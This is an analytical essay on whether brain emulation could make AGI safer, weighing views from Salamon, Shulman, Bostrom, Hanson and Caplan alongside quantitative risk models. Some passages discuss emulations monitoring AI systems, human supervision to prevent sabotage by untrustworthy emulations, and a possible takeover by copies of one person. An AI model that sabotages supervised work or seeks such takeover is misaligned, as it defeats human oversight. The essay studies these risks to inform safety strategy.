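One reason is that much of the safety work could start before the technology exists. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggests using existing psychology to choose whom to scan, and designing institutions in which emulations would gain nothing by misbehaving. Supervisors could later restart an emulated person repeatedly from the same saved state to test her reactions to many situations, much as Shulman had proposed for producing reliable officials. Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent some of this.

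Speed would also help, because many fast emulations could monitor later, less human AI systems. They would also have more time to think for each calculation a computer performs. To a researcher running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day experiment would feel like nearly three years, so she would have good reason to work out the theory first instead of relying on trial and error.

A developer with a rival close behind may skip safety work that it would have time for with a longer lead. Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. If a developer had the same lead in emulation and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures.

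### Four thousand years or twenty?

At the 2026 memo's limit of about five times human speed, the same lead gives 20 years. This is still a real gain, especially for work where each idea depends on the last, because hiring more people doesn't speed up such work much. But a lead of six months would give only two and a half years.

There would also be few emulations to do the work. By the memo's figures, one per cent of the world's AI chips could run about 50 emulations at the end of 2027. At five times human speed, they would do as much work as 250 people, for about $17.5 billion a year. A government that only wanted more safety research could get it far more cheaply by hiring human researchers.

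The other advantages of speed shrink as well. A one-day experiment would feel like five days to the emulation, which is hardly long enough to give it a reason to prefer theory over trial and error. An AI worker that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second would produce text about four times as fast as the emulation could read it. Better hardware might eventually run emulations much faster, but developers would use up their lead while waiting for it.

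Extra thinking time would also help careless developers if they had emulations. Participants in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a 2011 workshop on the subject, disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that dangerous AI research would speed up along with safety research unless cautious people controlled most of the emulations. Another replied that any group that controlled emulation would have little reason to rush, because AI would give it little that it didn't already have. Either way, the plan depends on who gets emulation first, which a funder of neuroscience has little control over.

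### Would emulations be trustworthy?

The case assumes that early emulations would share the values of the people they copy. Bostrom questions this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thinks copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work. He also points out that humans are often not very nice.

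In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wrote that the first productive emulations could loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs that engineers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to get more work out of them. A company or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage.

His answer was to have the untrustworthy emulations help develop trustworthy ones while people supervised them. Supervision limits how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and human supervisors have to do 10 days of it themselves to prevent sabotage. Emulations a hundred times as fast as people would finish the rest in under a day, so the project would take about 11 days, a ninefold speedup. At five times human speed, it would take 28 days, a speedup of about three and a half times.

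Eth is more optimistic. He argues that brains tolerate small errors, that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and that most people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves. He concedes that this preference might matter little in the world Hanson describes, where the market selects the most profitable workers. He also thinks a badly motivated emulation would be unlikely to take over immediately, since none of the world's seven billion human-level minds has done so. But those people could not copy themselves, and Salamon lists a takeover by copies of one person among the dangers of emulation.

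The memo's author doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can inspect an AI's internal states and will have put far more effort into testing it, and even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in such strange circumstances. The point about inspection is weaker than it sounds, because engineers could record an emulation's internal states just as completely, though they might struggle to interpret them. The worry about strange circumstances is more serious, because nobody can find out how a person reacts to being copied, sped up and put in charge of AI until it has been done to someone.

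Some supporters would go further and enhance an emulation step by step until it became a superintelligence with human values. The memo objects that small changes in brain chemistry already alter personality, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change.

### Two dangerous transitions

Even trustworthy emulations would leave the world facing the main danger, the transition to AI built from scratch. Bostrom argues that such AI will ultimately be more powerful than emulations, so the world has to go through that transition at some point. Developing emulation first would therefore mean two dangerous transitions, whereas emulation that followed a successful transition to AI would not add much risk.

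He accepts that the transition to AI might be safer if emulation came first. Emulations would already be numerous and fast when AI arrived, so its arrival would change things less abruptly. They would also be closer to the AI's level than humans are, which should make the AI easier for them to control. And the group that led in emulation might extend its lead and develop AI with little interference.

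Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe from going straight to AI, *b* the risk from the emulation transition, and *c* the risk from the later step to AI. Emulation first is safer if

(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *a*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *a* is 20 per cent. If *b* is 5 per cent, *c* has to be below about 16 per cent, so emulated researchers have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth. If *b* is 10 per cent, *c* has to be below about 11 per cent, and they have to cut the risk by nearly half. So even if the emulation transition is fairly safe, they still have to make the AI transition substantially safer.

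Eth thinks emulations could meet it. An AI's designers have to work out what people value and express it in a form the AI can use, and he expects clever, fast emulations to be better at both. They could also give an AI far more feedback from which to learn human values. He argues that if such emulations couldn't build AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to.

That is persuasive if both teams have the same amount of time and are under the same pressure. But he notes that competition in Hanson's em economy might lead firms to neglect safeguards, and very able researchers can do worse than ordinary ones if their employer is desperate to finish first. He also relies on Hanson's estimate of how fast emulations would think, and their advantage would be much smaller at five times human speed.

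Bostrom isn't sure that a slower transition would be better, or that emulation would bring one. A slower transition would give people longer to respond, but it would also make many competing powers more likely to emerge, which he considers dangerous. On balance, he thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he finds the overall effect unclear once the second is included.

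His chapter also describes three views that make promoting emulation look more attractive: pessimism about people learning to control AI unaided, less worry about a second transition or many competing powers, and an expectation that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time. The last view is now hard to hold for anyone who expects human-level AI within ten years, since the published dates for emulation are decades away.

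### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. A funder can hardly speed up progress in computer hardware but could pay for more brain imaging and computational neuroscience. However, this research would also help neuromorphic AI.

Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which he considers the most dangerous kind, before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person. Eth agrees, and plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. AI that borrows nothing from the brain can at least have an orderly design. Safety falls as designs borrow more from the brain, because they become messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises again only near a complete copy, which would have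 compassion and other human values.

In the earlier example, with *b* at 5 per cent and *c* at 10, emulation first carries a total risk of 14.5 per cent, while going straight to AI built from scratch carries 20. Suppose that neuromorphic AI carries 30. A push for emulation takes some of the probability of coming first from AI built from scratch and divides it between the other two. This reduces the overall risk only if emulation gains nearly two percentage points for every point that neuromorphic AI gains.

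Some critics think almost any push would fail this test. Some parts of the brain are much harder to model than others, so researchers will be able to emulate the easier parts long before they can emulate a whole person. Emulating those parts could make AI more capable without giving it a person's values, which depend on nearly all of the brain working together. On this view, a project would have to be nearly complete to do good, and one that got anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the way would do harm.

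Machine learning could make the problem worse. If researchers can't measure how a neuron changes, they can train a model to fill the gap until the whole system performs well. Finding a rule that works is easier than finding the one the brain uses, so the result might act like a person for half a minute and then gradually become something else. Secrecy is an unreliable solution because the project would be large and last many years. Researchers could leave out the learning rules, but an emulation without them would be little use for safety research.

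Neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far. An appendix to the 2026 memo classifies 20 major advances in neural networks. Only two clearly drew on neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which process images. Thirteen did not draw on it at all, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo's central estimate is that neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant research. Together these imply that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by 0.2 per cent of a year, or less than a day.

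Critics can reply that emulation research hasn't yet got far enough to produce anything dangerous. This is fair, because an average over past decades could easily miss one large discovery. The memo tries to allow for that by supposing a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward five years, which would raise neuroscience's contribution to 10 per cent.

The danger also depends on how AI is progressing, and it is greatest where emulation has the best chance of coming first. If ordinary AI methods stall, emulation has a real chance, and an idea from the brain might be what AI developers are missing. Lessons from a half-finished emulation will hardly matter if ordinary methods reach human level within a few years, but then emulation will have almost no chance of coming first.

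Supporters have looked for research that would help emulation more than it helps AI. Brain scanning is one candidate because a wiring map may be of little use to AI developers without good models of the cells. But researchers will collect huge amounts of scan data before anyone finishes scanning a whole human brain, and developers could train AI to imitate the patterns in it. Eth prefers probes small enough to record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. He thinks emulation almost certainly needs them, but he says they would also benefit neuroscience in general, which is one of the two main requirements for neuromorphic AI.

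Groups that discussed the question reached conclusions that sound different. Salamon mentions an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit in which the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to human-level AI. After the 2011 summit, a two-day workshop considered whether to hasten emulation. Participants in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quote its report, which gives the group's best guess as no.

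The group put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 per cent if AI built from scratch came first. But it thought neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. Timing was its main tiebreaker, because emulation research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The two results are compatible, because emulation could be the safer route and still be a bad thing to speed up. Neither is strong evidence, since the first was an informal poll and the workshop's organisers acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected opinions.

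### Would a pause on AI change the answer?

The 2026 memo argues that emulations could reduce the risk from AI only if countries recognised the danger and agreed to pause AI development. In its model, the pause begins when AI can already do most of the remaining research on emulation, which then takes about a year. Spending money on emulation now is useful if it helps emulations arrive before the agreement collapses.

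Let *h* be the rate at which the pause collapses per month, *T* the number of months needed to build emulations, and *D* the number of months that earlier spending saves. The chance that the pause lasts *T* months is e^(−*hT*). Finishing *D* months sooner makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those months. When *D* is small, the chance of this is about

*h* · *D* · e^(−*hT*)

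The formula gives a small value if the pause is very stable, because *h* is tiny and emulations will arrive in time anyway, and also if it is very fragile, because e^(−*hT*) is tiny and they will be too late anyway. The value is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning the average pause lasts as long as the work takes. It is then *D*/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718, which is 0.9 per cent with *T* at 12 months and *D* at 0.3.

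*D* is only about nine days because the author expects advanced AI to redo or surpass most of today's work. If human-level AI is ten years away, he thinks the whole field will spend $600 million by then and save two months. A $100 million investment would account for about 15 per cent of the time saved. A longer wait wouldn't increase *D* much, because the field would achieve more but the investment would be a smaller part of the total.

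He uses 0.3 per cent instead of the maximum of 0.9, since the pause is unlikely to have the ideal collapse rate. He then multiplies it by a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a pause. Finally, he assumes that getting emulations in time would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

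Funders often measure such effects in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On his figures, the $100 million would lower the risk by 0.03 basis points, a rate of 0.3 per billion dollars. Spending a full billion would lower it by only 0.05 basis points, because he thinks that would save just half a month. The first $10 million would reduce risk more efficiently, at a rate of 1.5 basis points per billion, and he thinks an investment of that size might be worthwhile.

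Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the $100 million case | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The pause has the ideal collapse rate | 0.9 |
| Emulations lower the risk by 1 percentage point, not 10 | 0.03 |
| The money saves 3 months, not 0.3 | About 3 |
| The chance of a pause in which emulations are useful is 10 per cent, not 1 | 3 |

Of the four inputs, the collapse rate affects the result least. The author's 0.3 per cent fits a pause that lasts about seven years on average or one that lasts under four months, and any average length in between gives a higher figure. Each of the other three inputs can change the result tenfold. The 1 per cent is especially hard to check because it combines a guess about diplomacy with a guess about what emulations would be good for. Someone who gave a pause a 10 per cent chance, and emulations an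 even chance of being useful in one, would replace the 1 per cent with 5 per cent and get 1.5 basis points per billion.

The 0.9 per cent ceiling also depends on the collapse rate staying constant. A real agreement might be most likely to fail around a particular date, such as an election or a renewal. If the date of collapse followed a bell curve centred on month 12, with a standard deviation of three months, finishing nine days sooner would make the difference about 4 per cent of the time.

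A pause could also start before human-level AI, in which case people would have to do the research themselves. If emulation would then take 30 years and early spending shortened that by one year, the formula's maximum would be about 1.2 per cent, not much higher than before. But the pause would have to last 30 years on average to reach that maximum.

The calculation leaves out the risk from speeding up AI, which could cancel the benefit even on the author's own figures. He treats an acceleration of less than a day as negligible, but the benefit is tiny too. If an extra year to prepare for AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing 0.8 days of preparation would outweigh the benefit of the $100 million. Anyone worried enough about AI to consider this plan would probably expect a year of preparation to lower the risk by more than that.

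### If emulation is impossible

The pause model assumes that researchers would eventually succeed at emulation. If there is only a 50% chance that emulation is possible, the memo's figure of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars falls to 0.15. The cost stays the same, and so does most of the risk of helping neuromorphic AI.

If emulation is certainly impossible, Salamon and Shulman's plan has no benefit, and pursuing it uses money and time that could have gone into making AI safe. Shulman's methods for supervising untrustworthy emulations might still work for AI systems, because developers also want productive work from those systems without giving them a chance to sabotage it. A long lead would still allow more safety work, but researchers would have to do it at human speed or trust an AI to help.

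If emulation were impossible, Bostrom's warning about two transitions would be unnecessary, but the inequality behind it would still help in judging other intermediate steps, such as biological enhancement. Enhanced researchers would have to reduce the later risk from AI by more than any risk that enhancement created.

If emulation is impossible, the argument about partial success becomes stronger, because the research could only ever produce partial results. In the example with neuromorphic AI, every percentage point that neuromorphic AI gained would be a loss with nothing to offset it. The exception is an obstacle that might also stop the parts from working, such as a non-physical mind that moves neurons unpredictably.

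The formula for the pause applies to any safety project, not just emulation. It gives the value of finishing *D* months sooner when an agreement might collapse before the project is done. For a 12-month project, saving one month raises the chance of finishing in time by up to about 3 percentage points. Governments that expected a pause could use the formula to decide which AI safety work to start in advance.

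## How much research the emulation scenario deserves

Studying how emulations would change the world takes far fewer resources than trying to build them. It takes an economist a few years, and the work is unlikely to help anyone build neuromorphic AI. So someone who opposes a push for emulation could still want more analysis of the transition, provided that emulation has some real chance of coming first.

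Hanson told Horgan that if the future is important enough to deserve a hundred books on different scenarios, any scenario with at least a one per cent chance of happening deserves one of them. He thinks the em scenario qualifies.

The threshold depends on the assumption that the future deserves a hundred books. If it deserved only ten, a scenario would need a 10 per cent chance to merit one. Hanson thinks scholars neglect the future, and Wescott's profile of him quotes his claim that "relative to the future, our study of the past has hit diminishing returns". The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* agrees that the right amount of effort isn't zero, though he admits that theorising without evidence from the future can look like playing tennis without a net. Neither argument establishes how many books the future deserves, but a hundred seems modest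 next to the number that historians write.

### Applying the rule

In the illustrative race with AI, emulation had an 8 per cent chance of coming first if it is possible, and a 4 per cent chance if it has only an even chance of being possible. Someone who expects AI within about five years might put the chance at 1 per cent. All three figures pass the threshold. Even Caplan (2016), one of the book's harshest critics, could believe in a 1 per cent chance that ems will emerge within a century.

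But a book about the right scenario can still be wrong about what happens in it. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of situations if his assumptions held. A reader closer to Caplan might say 10 per cent. Multiplying by these figures lowers the estimated value of the analysis enough to change the conclusion about how much research the scenario deserves.

| Chance that emulation comes first | If the analysis is useful 30% of the time | If it is useful 10% of the time |
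|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4% (passes) | 0.8% (fails) |
| 4% | 1.2% (passes) | 0.4% (fails) |
| 1% | 0.3% (fails) | 0.1% (fails) |

This test is fair only if we also apply it to the other ninety-nine books. If each of them also has a 30 per cent chance of being useful, the factor cancels out and emulation still deserves one book in a hundred. It deserves more only if it is easier to analyse than the alternatives. Hanson has argued since 1994 that it is, because emulations would have familiar minds. If a typical scenario book had a 10 per cent chance of being useful and his had a 30 per cent chance, a 1 per cent chance of emulation would justify as much research as a 3 per cent chance of something else. That advantage has probably shrunk, since economists can now study real AI systems.

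The rule's result also depends on how finely people divide the future into scenarios. "Emulation comes first" is a broad scenario. Hanson's is narrower because it also assumes light regulation and ems that are hard to modify. Someone could split human-level AI into two hundred variants, each with a chance of less than half a per cent, and conclude that none of them deserves a book. The rule works only if each scenario is about as broad as one book can usefully cover.

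If research is allocated in proportion to a scenario's probability, and emulation has a 1 per cent chance, Hanson's *The Age of Em* already fills emulation's share. More work is justified only if the chance is higher or there is a reason to give emulation more than its proportional share.

### Stakes and falling returns

One such reason would be that emulation matters more than most scenarios. The rule treats all scenarios as equally important, but Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that research should be roughly proportional to likelihood, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". An emulation transition would surely deserve a large kicker. But so would human-level AI, its main rival, so this adjustment favors emulation only over minor scenarios.

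How much research a scenario deserves also depends on how much people can do about it. Suppose emulation has a 4 per cent chance of coming first and the same stakes as AI, but a good study of it could prevent twice as much of the harm as a study of AI could. Emulation should then count as if its chance were 8 per cent. If governments would ignore any warning until the transition was over, emulation should count for almost nothing.

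Hanson also argues that studying a scenario has diminishing returns, because the first people to study it make the easy discoveries. He therefore thinks attention should be spread across scenarios more evenly than probability is. He estimated that perhaps 100 times more people worked on standard AI scenarios than on emulation, and doubted that AI was 100 times more likely. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, quotes this argument and tests it with a simple model.

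In the model, exactly one of several scenarios will happen, and scenario *i* has probability *P<sub>i</sub>*. A planner divides one unit of effort among the scenarios, giving scenario *i* a share *a<sub>i</sub>*. The payoff is the square root of the effort spent on the scenario that happens, so four times the effort only doubles the payoff.

Sandberg had shared Hanson's intuition, but his simulations contradicted it. A planner who knew the probabilities did best by giving the likely scenarios more than a proportional share of effort. This is because the planner wants to maximise the sum of *P<sub>i</sub>*√*a<sub>i</sub>*, which is greatest when *P<sub>i</sub>*/√*a<sub>i</sub>* is the same for every scenario. Each share should therefore be proportional to the square of the probability.

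The one-percent rule divides effort in strict proportion to each scenario's probability. This is best if the payoff grows with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. Hanson's more even spread requires returns that fall faster than that. The table divides a hundred books among four scenarios. In the last column, each doubling of effort halves what researchers have left to learn.

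| Chance of the scenario | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Returns that level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77.8 books | 60 books | 45.2 books |
| 31% | 20.8 | 31 | 32.5 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 8 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 | 5.8 |

So a 1 per cent scenario might deserve anything from a fiftieth of a book to nearly six books. The claim that emulation is neglected is just as sensitive to the assumed returns on research. If emulation has an 8 per cent chance and AI has the other 92, logarithmic returns justify about 12 times as much work on AI as on emulation, while square-root returns justify 132 times as much, which would make Hanson's estimate of 100 about right.

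Returns to research probably do fall fast on this subject. The first careful study established that copying would push wages towards the cost of hardware, and later studies can't make that discovery again. Sandberg also thinks that returns diminish strongly for most kinds of forecasting, and he ultimately sides with Hanson.

His other reason is that nobody knows the probabilities. When he replaced the planner's estimates with pure noise, an even split did best. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that a car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no such record for existential risk from AI. There isn't one for brain emulation either, so nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from 0.3 per cent, and it would be a mistake to base a funding decision on the difference.

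Assuming complete ignorance would also be wrong, since it would give an alien invasion as much attention as AI. We have some evidence about when each technology might arrive, though experts interpret it very differently. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad spread of dates for AI. That spread raises the chance that emulation comes first. Someone torn between a median of 5 years for AI and a median of 30 gave emulation about a 20 per cent chance of coming first if it is possible. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is possible, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent. Multiplying that by 30 per cent gives about 3 per cent, which still easily passes Hanson's rule.

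### Can such a detailed forecast be right?

Hanson's book spends two pages on how people might swear in the far future. In his review for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts that Hanson states modest odds but finds the amount of detail overconfident in itself. The low score he gives John Watkins's 1900 predictions supports this criticism, as does Watkins's mistaken expectation that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander points out that Hanson often reasons in the same way, assuming that competition will lead ems to the best institutions. These institutions include prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades with mixed success.

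Competition would probably be fiercer among ems than it was among spelling systems, but the comparison is still a good reason to trust some chapters less than others. The wage argument depends on only a few people being willing to be copied, whereas the argument for prediction markets depends on whole organisations giving up habits that suit the people in charge.

Alexander also thinks that much of the book, including the chapters on love and leisure, would be useless if employers could adjust an em's reward centres directly. They could then produce workers who never wanted to think about anything but the task. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that people who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that office relationships matter. He is right about the brains people have now. But the evidence comes from workers whose motives nobody can edit,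 so it can't show how productive workers with edited motives would be.

Caplan's objections start from Hanson's own premises. After checking passages from the five random pages, Caplan lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from at least 90 per cent to 80. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same 23 passages. He set aside four because he thought Caplan had misread them, couldn't judge them, or disagreed only about a word. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19, so by his marking Hanson was wrong about 12, or 63 per cent. Six of those 12 disagreements came from Caplan's belief that employers would copy docile, "robot-like" people. Without that belief, Caplan would have marked six of the 19 wrong, or just under a third.

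An author is not the ideal judge of his own book, and the marked pages came from only half of its sections. The pattern of errors is still informative, because most of the difference between a poor score and a fairly good one depends on who gets copied, a question more research could address.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about what makes a forecast correct. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to judge each forecast by what simple, widely accepted academic theory implies, given his premises. Caplan answers that no accepted theory predicts which people employers would copy. Hanson's standard is reasonable for judging his skill, but a government preparing for emulations would care whether the forecasts were true.

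The dispute about docility was never settled. Caplan's main example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked fast and well in fear of execution. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he read up on the economics of slavery and found no support for the view that all ems would be slaves. He adds that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. This weakens Caplan's case for the earliest ems, but it has less bearing on later ones, whose owners might simply buy a file.

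Caplan and Hanson disagree most about growth. Caplan gives a one-in-a-million chance that the economy would double every month if ems arrived, and predicts that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. He argues that faster growth runs into more obstacles, such as zoning rules or scarce resources, which could slow an em economy. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that one could have said the same before farming and before industry. Those two precedents are weak evidence for a doubling time of one month, but they are enough to make Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate look far too confident.

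### What each added detail costs

Sandberg's review of the book mentions the conjunction fallacy. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but makes the whole story less likely to be true. Suppose that a book makes 20 independent predictions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.2 per cent. The book can still be a good guide, because on average 16 of the predictions will be right, and someone drafting a law on em retirement needs only the few that bear on retirement.

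Hanson relies on this. He told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a conclusion, and that readers can reject some of them while most of the book "goes through just fine". His list of results that don't depend on ems being docile includes low wages, fast growth and cities whose size depends on traffic congestion.

The weak point is the assumption that the predictions are independent. If all 20 depended on one premise with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the average number correct would still be 16, but all 20 would be right four times in five and all would be wrong otherwise. Hanson's book falls somewhere between these cases. Caplan's marks suggest that beliefs about em personality affect about a third of the passages.

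The growth estimate is another shared premise. Econlib quotes Hanson choosing an economic doubling time of one month "to use in the rest of this book", and his typical em speed of 1,000 times human follows from that choice. If the economy doubled once a year, an em could fit a full career into one doubling at only 83 times human speed. Everything he infers from the higher speed, such as how remote biological humans would seem, would also need revising.

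Planners can also misuse a good scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that officials who plan around a single scenario tend to fix on its initial estimates and never revise them, and that even those who commission several often fix on one. Hanson shares part of this worry. He told Fitch that vivid detail might persuade readers of assumptions it doesn't support. Sandberg suggests asking which small changes to the assumptions would change the outcome most. A short study that varied the growth rate and the docility of ems would probably be more useful now than another long one that kept both fixed.

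### Waiting for a warning sign

Hanson also told AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people will know more later and money spent on it now could go to other things. The same argument applies to studying emulation.

Suppose that a study costs 10 and is worth 100 if emulation comes first, which has an 8 per cent chance, and nothing otherwise. Starting now brings in 8 on average and costs 10, a loss of 2. Now suppose that some warning sign always appears before emulation comes first, and appears 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The chance of seeing the sign is

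0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.172

Someone who waits for the sign does the study only 17.2 per cent of the time. This subtracts an average of 1.72 from the expected benefit, which is still the full 8, so waiting gains about 6.3. When the sign appears, the chance that emulation will come first rises from 8 per cent to about 47 per cent.

This assumes there is still time to finish the study. If the chance of finishing in time is *q*, waiting gains 8*q* − 1.72, which is positive if *q* is above about 22 per cent. This threshold is higher when emulation is more likely. With a 25 per cent chance that emulation comes first, starting now gains 15, and waiting is better only if *q* is above 73 per cent.

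Waiting to study the emulation scenario is risky because the last obstacle may be working out the rules by which synapses change, and that breakthrough could come with little warning. A convincing mouse emulation would be a useful sign, and Schons's dates put it about a decade before a human one. But if advanced AI did the research during a pause, the 2026 memo suggests that emulation might take little more than a year. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so a study that came a year late would miss much of it.

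The passage of time can serve as a sign too. In the illustrative race, emulation couldn't arrive in the first 20 years, and human-level AI had a 25 per cent chance of not arriving in that time. A researcher could wait 20 years and begin only if AI still hadn't arrived. That plan costs 2.5 on average and brings in about 8.3, a gain of 5.8. But if the study takes three years, there is a 27 per cent chance that emulation would arrive before it was finished, which cuts the gain to 3.6. Starting in year 17 removes that risk, but the researcher would pay for the study slightly more often, so the gain would be about 5.3.

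A partial study is a form of insurance. Suppose that a short version costs 2 and is worth 45 if emulation comes first, and that completing it costs another 8 and adds the remaining 55. If *q* is below about 54 per cent, it is better to do the short version now and the rest after a warning than to leave everything until the warning. Hanson's *The Age of Em* already provides much of this insurance, which strengthens the case for waiting.

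The main argument against waiting is that a study might be useful whatever happens, for instance through lessons about AI workers. The example assumed such lessons were worth nothing. If the sign never appears, waiting saves the 10 that the study would have used. In that case, starting now is better only if the lessons are worth more than 10, a tenth of what the study is worth if emulation comes first. Someone who expects that much from the lessons might do better to study AI directly, as Hanson himself proposed to Open Philanthropy in 2015. Some decisions also can't wait for a sign. For example, a funder considering a push for emulation needs to know beforehand how dangerous an emulation transition would be.

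### Should feasibility come first?

It seems natural to ask whether emulation is possible before working out its consequences. Sandberg's review cites Nordmann, who calls the practice of assuming something outrageous and then deriving its consequences "if-then ethics" and considers it a waste of intellectual effort. Sandberg thinks there are fairly strong arguments for emulation, but that Hanson spent too little of his book on them. Alexander complains of a double standard. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations, yet as far as Alexander could tell, he didn't ask a single neuroscientist when scanning and simulation would be ready.

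A feasibility test saves money on transition analysis only if its result could change what researchers do. Suppose that emulation has an even chance of being possible and, if it is, an 8 per cent chance of coming first. Starting the study in the earlier example now would then lose 6 on average. The average loss would be 2 if the test proved that emulation was possible, and 10 if it proved that it was impossible. The study isn't worth starting now in any of these cases, so the test has no value for this decision.

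The result is different if AI is further away. Suppose emulation, if it is possible, has a 25 per cent chance of coming first. Doing the study without a test then gains 2.5 on average. With a test, researchers could do the study only in the half of cases where emulation turned out to be possible, and gain 15 in each, for an overall average of 7.5. The test would therefore be worth up to 5, half the price of the study.

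Laboratory tests cost far more than that. Schons's optimistic estimate for a mouse connectome is $100 million, which would pay for hundreds of books like Hanson's, and even a complete mouse connectome wouldn't prove that anyone could emulate a person. The case for such experiments has to rest on their value as neuroscience or as steps towards emulation. Only cheap feasibility work, such as surveys of neuroscientists and rough engineering estimates, should come before more transition analysis. Sandberg's model has similar implications. If a little effort would reveal a lot about how likely the scenarios are, researchers should make that effort first and then put the rest into analysing the scenarios. They should go straight to the analysis when the probabilities are hard to learn.

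Quick feasibility work can also improve the analysis itself. A calculation like the one behind the memo's limit of five times human speed takes an afternoon, and it could have saved months of work on how fast emulations would run.

Hanson's economics can also help neuroscientists decide what to study. His conclusions hardly depend on the price of a scan, but they depend heavily on how much an emulation costs to run and how well it can learn on the job. A neuroscientist who wanted to know whether the labour market was at risk would therefore study learning before working on cheaper microscopes.

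Caplan would apply the same order to the social premises. He ranked Hanson at the 99th percentile or higher for the number of forecasts, but wrote on Econlib that he wished Hanson had spent "vastly more time getting the foundations right". He also thinks that futurism informed by social science deserves far more attention. Of the foundations, he cares most about which workers an employer would choose to copy, and researchers can study that without a brain scanner. Hanson asked him to name any highly productive workers who were "robot-like" in Caplan's sense, and labour economists could look for them in data on current workers.
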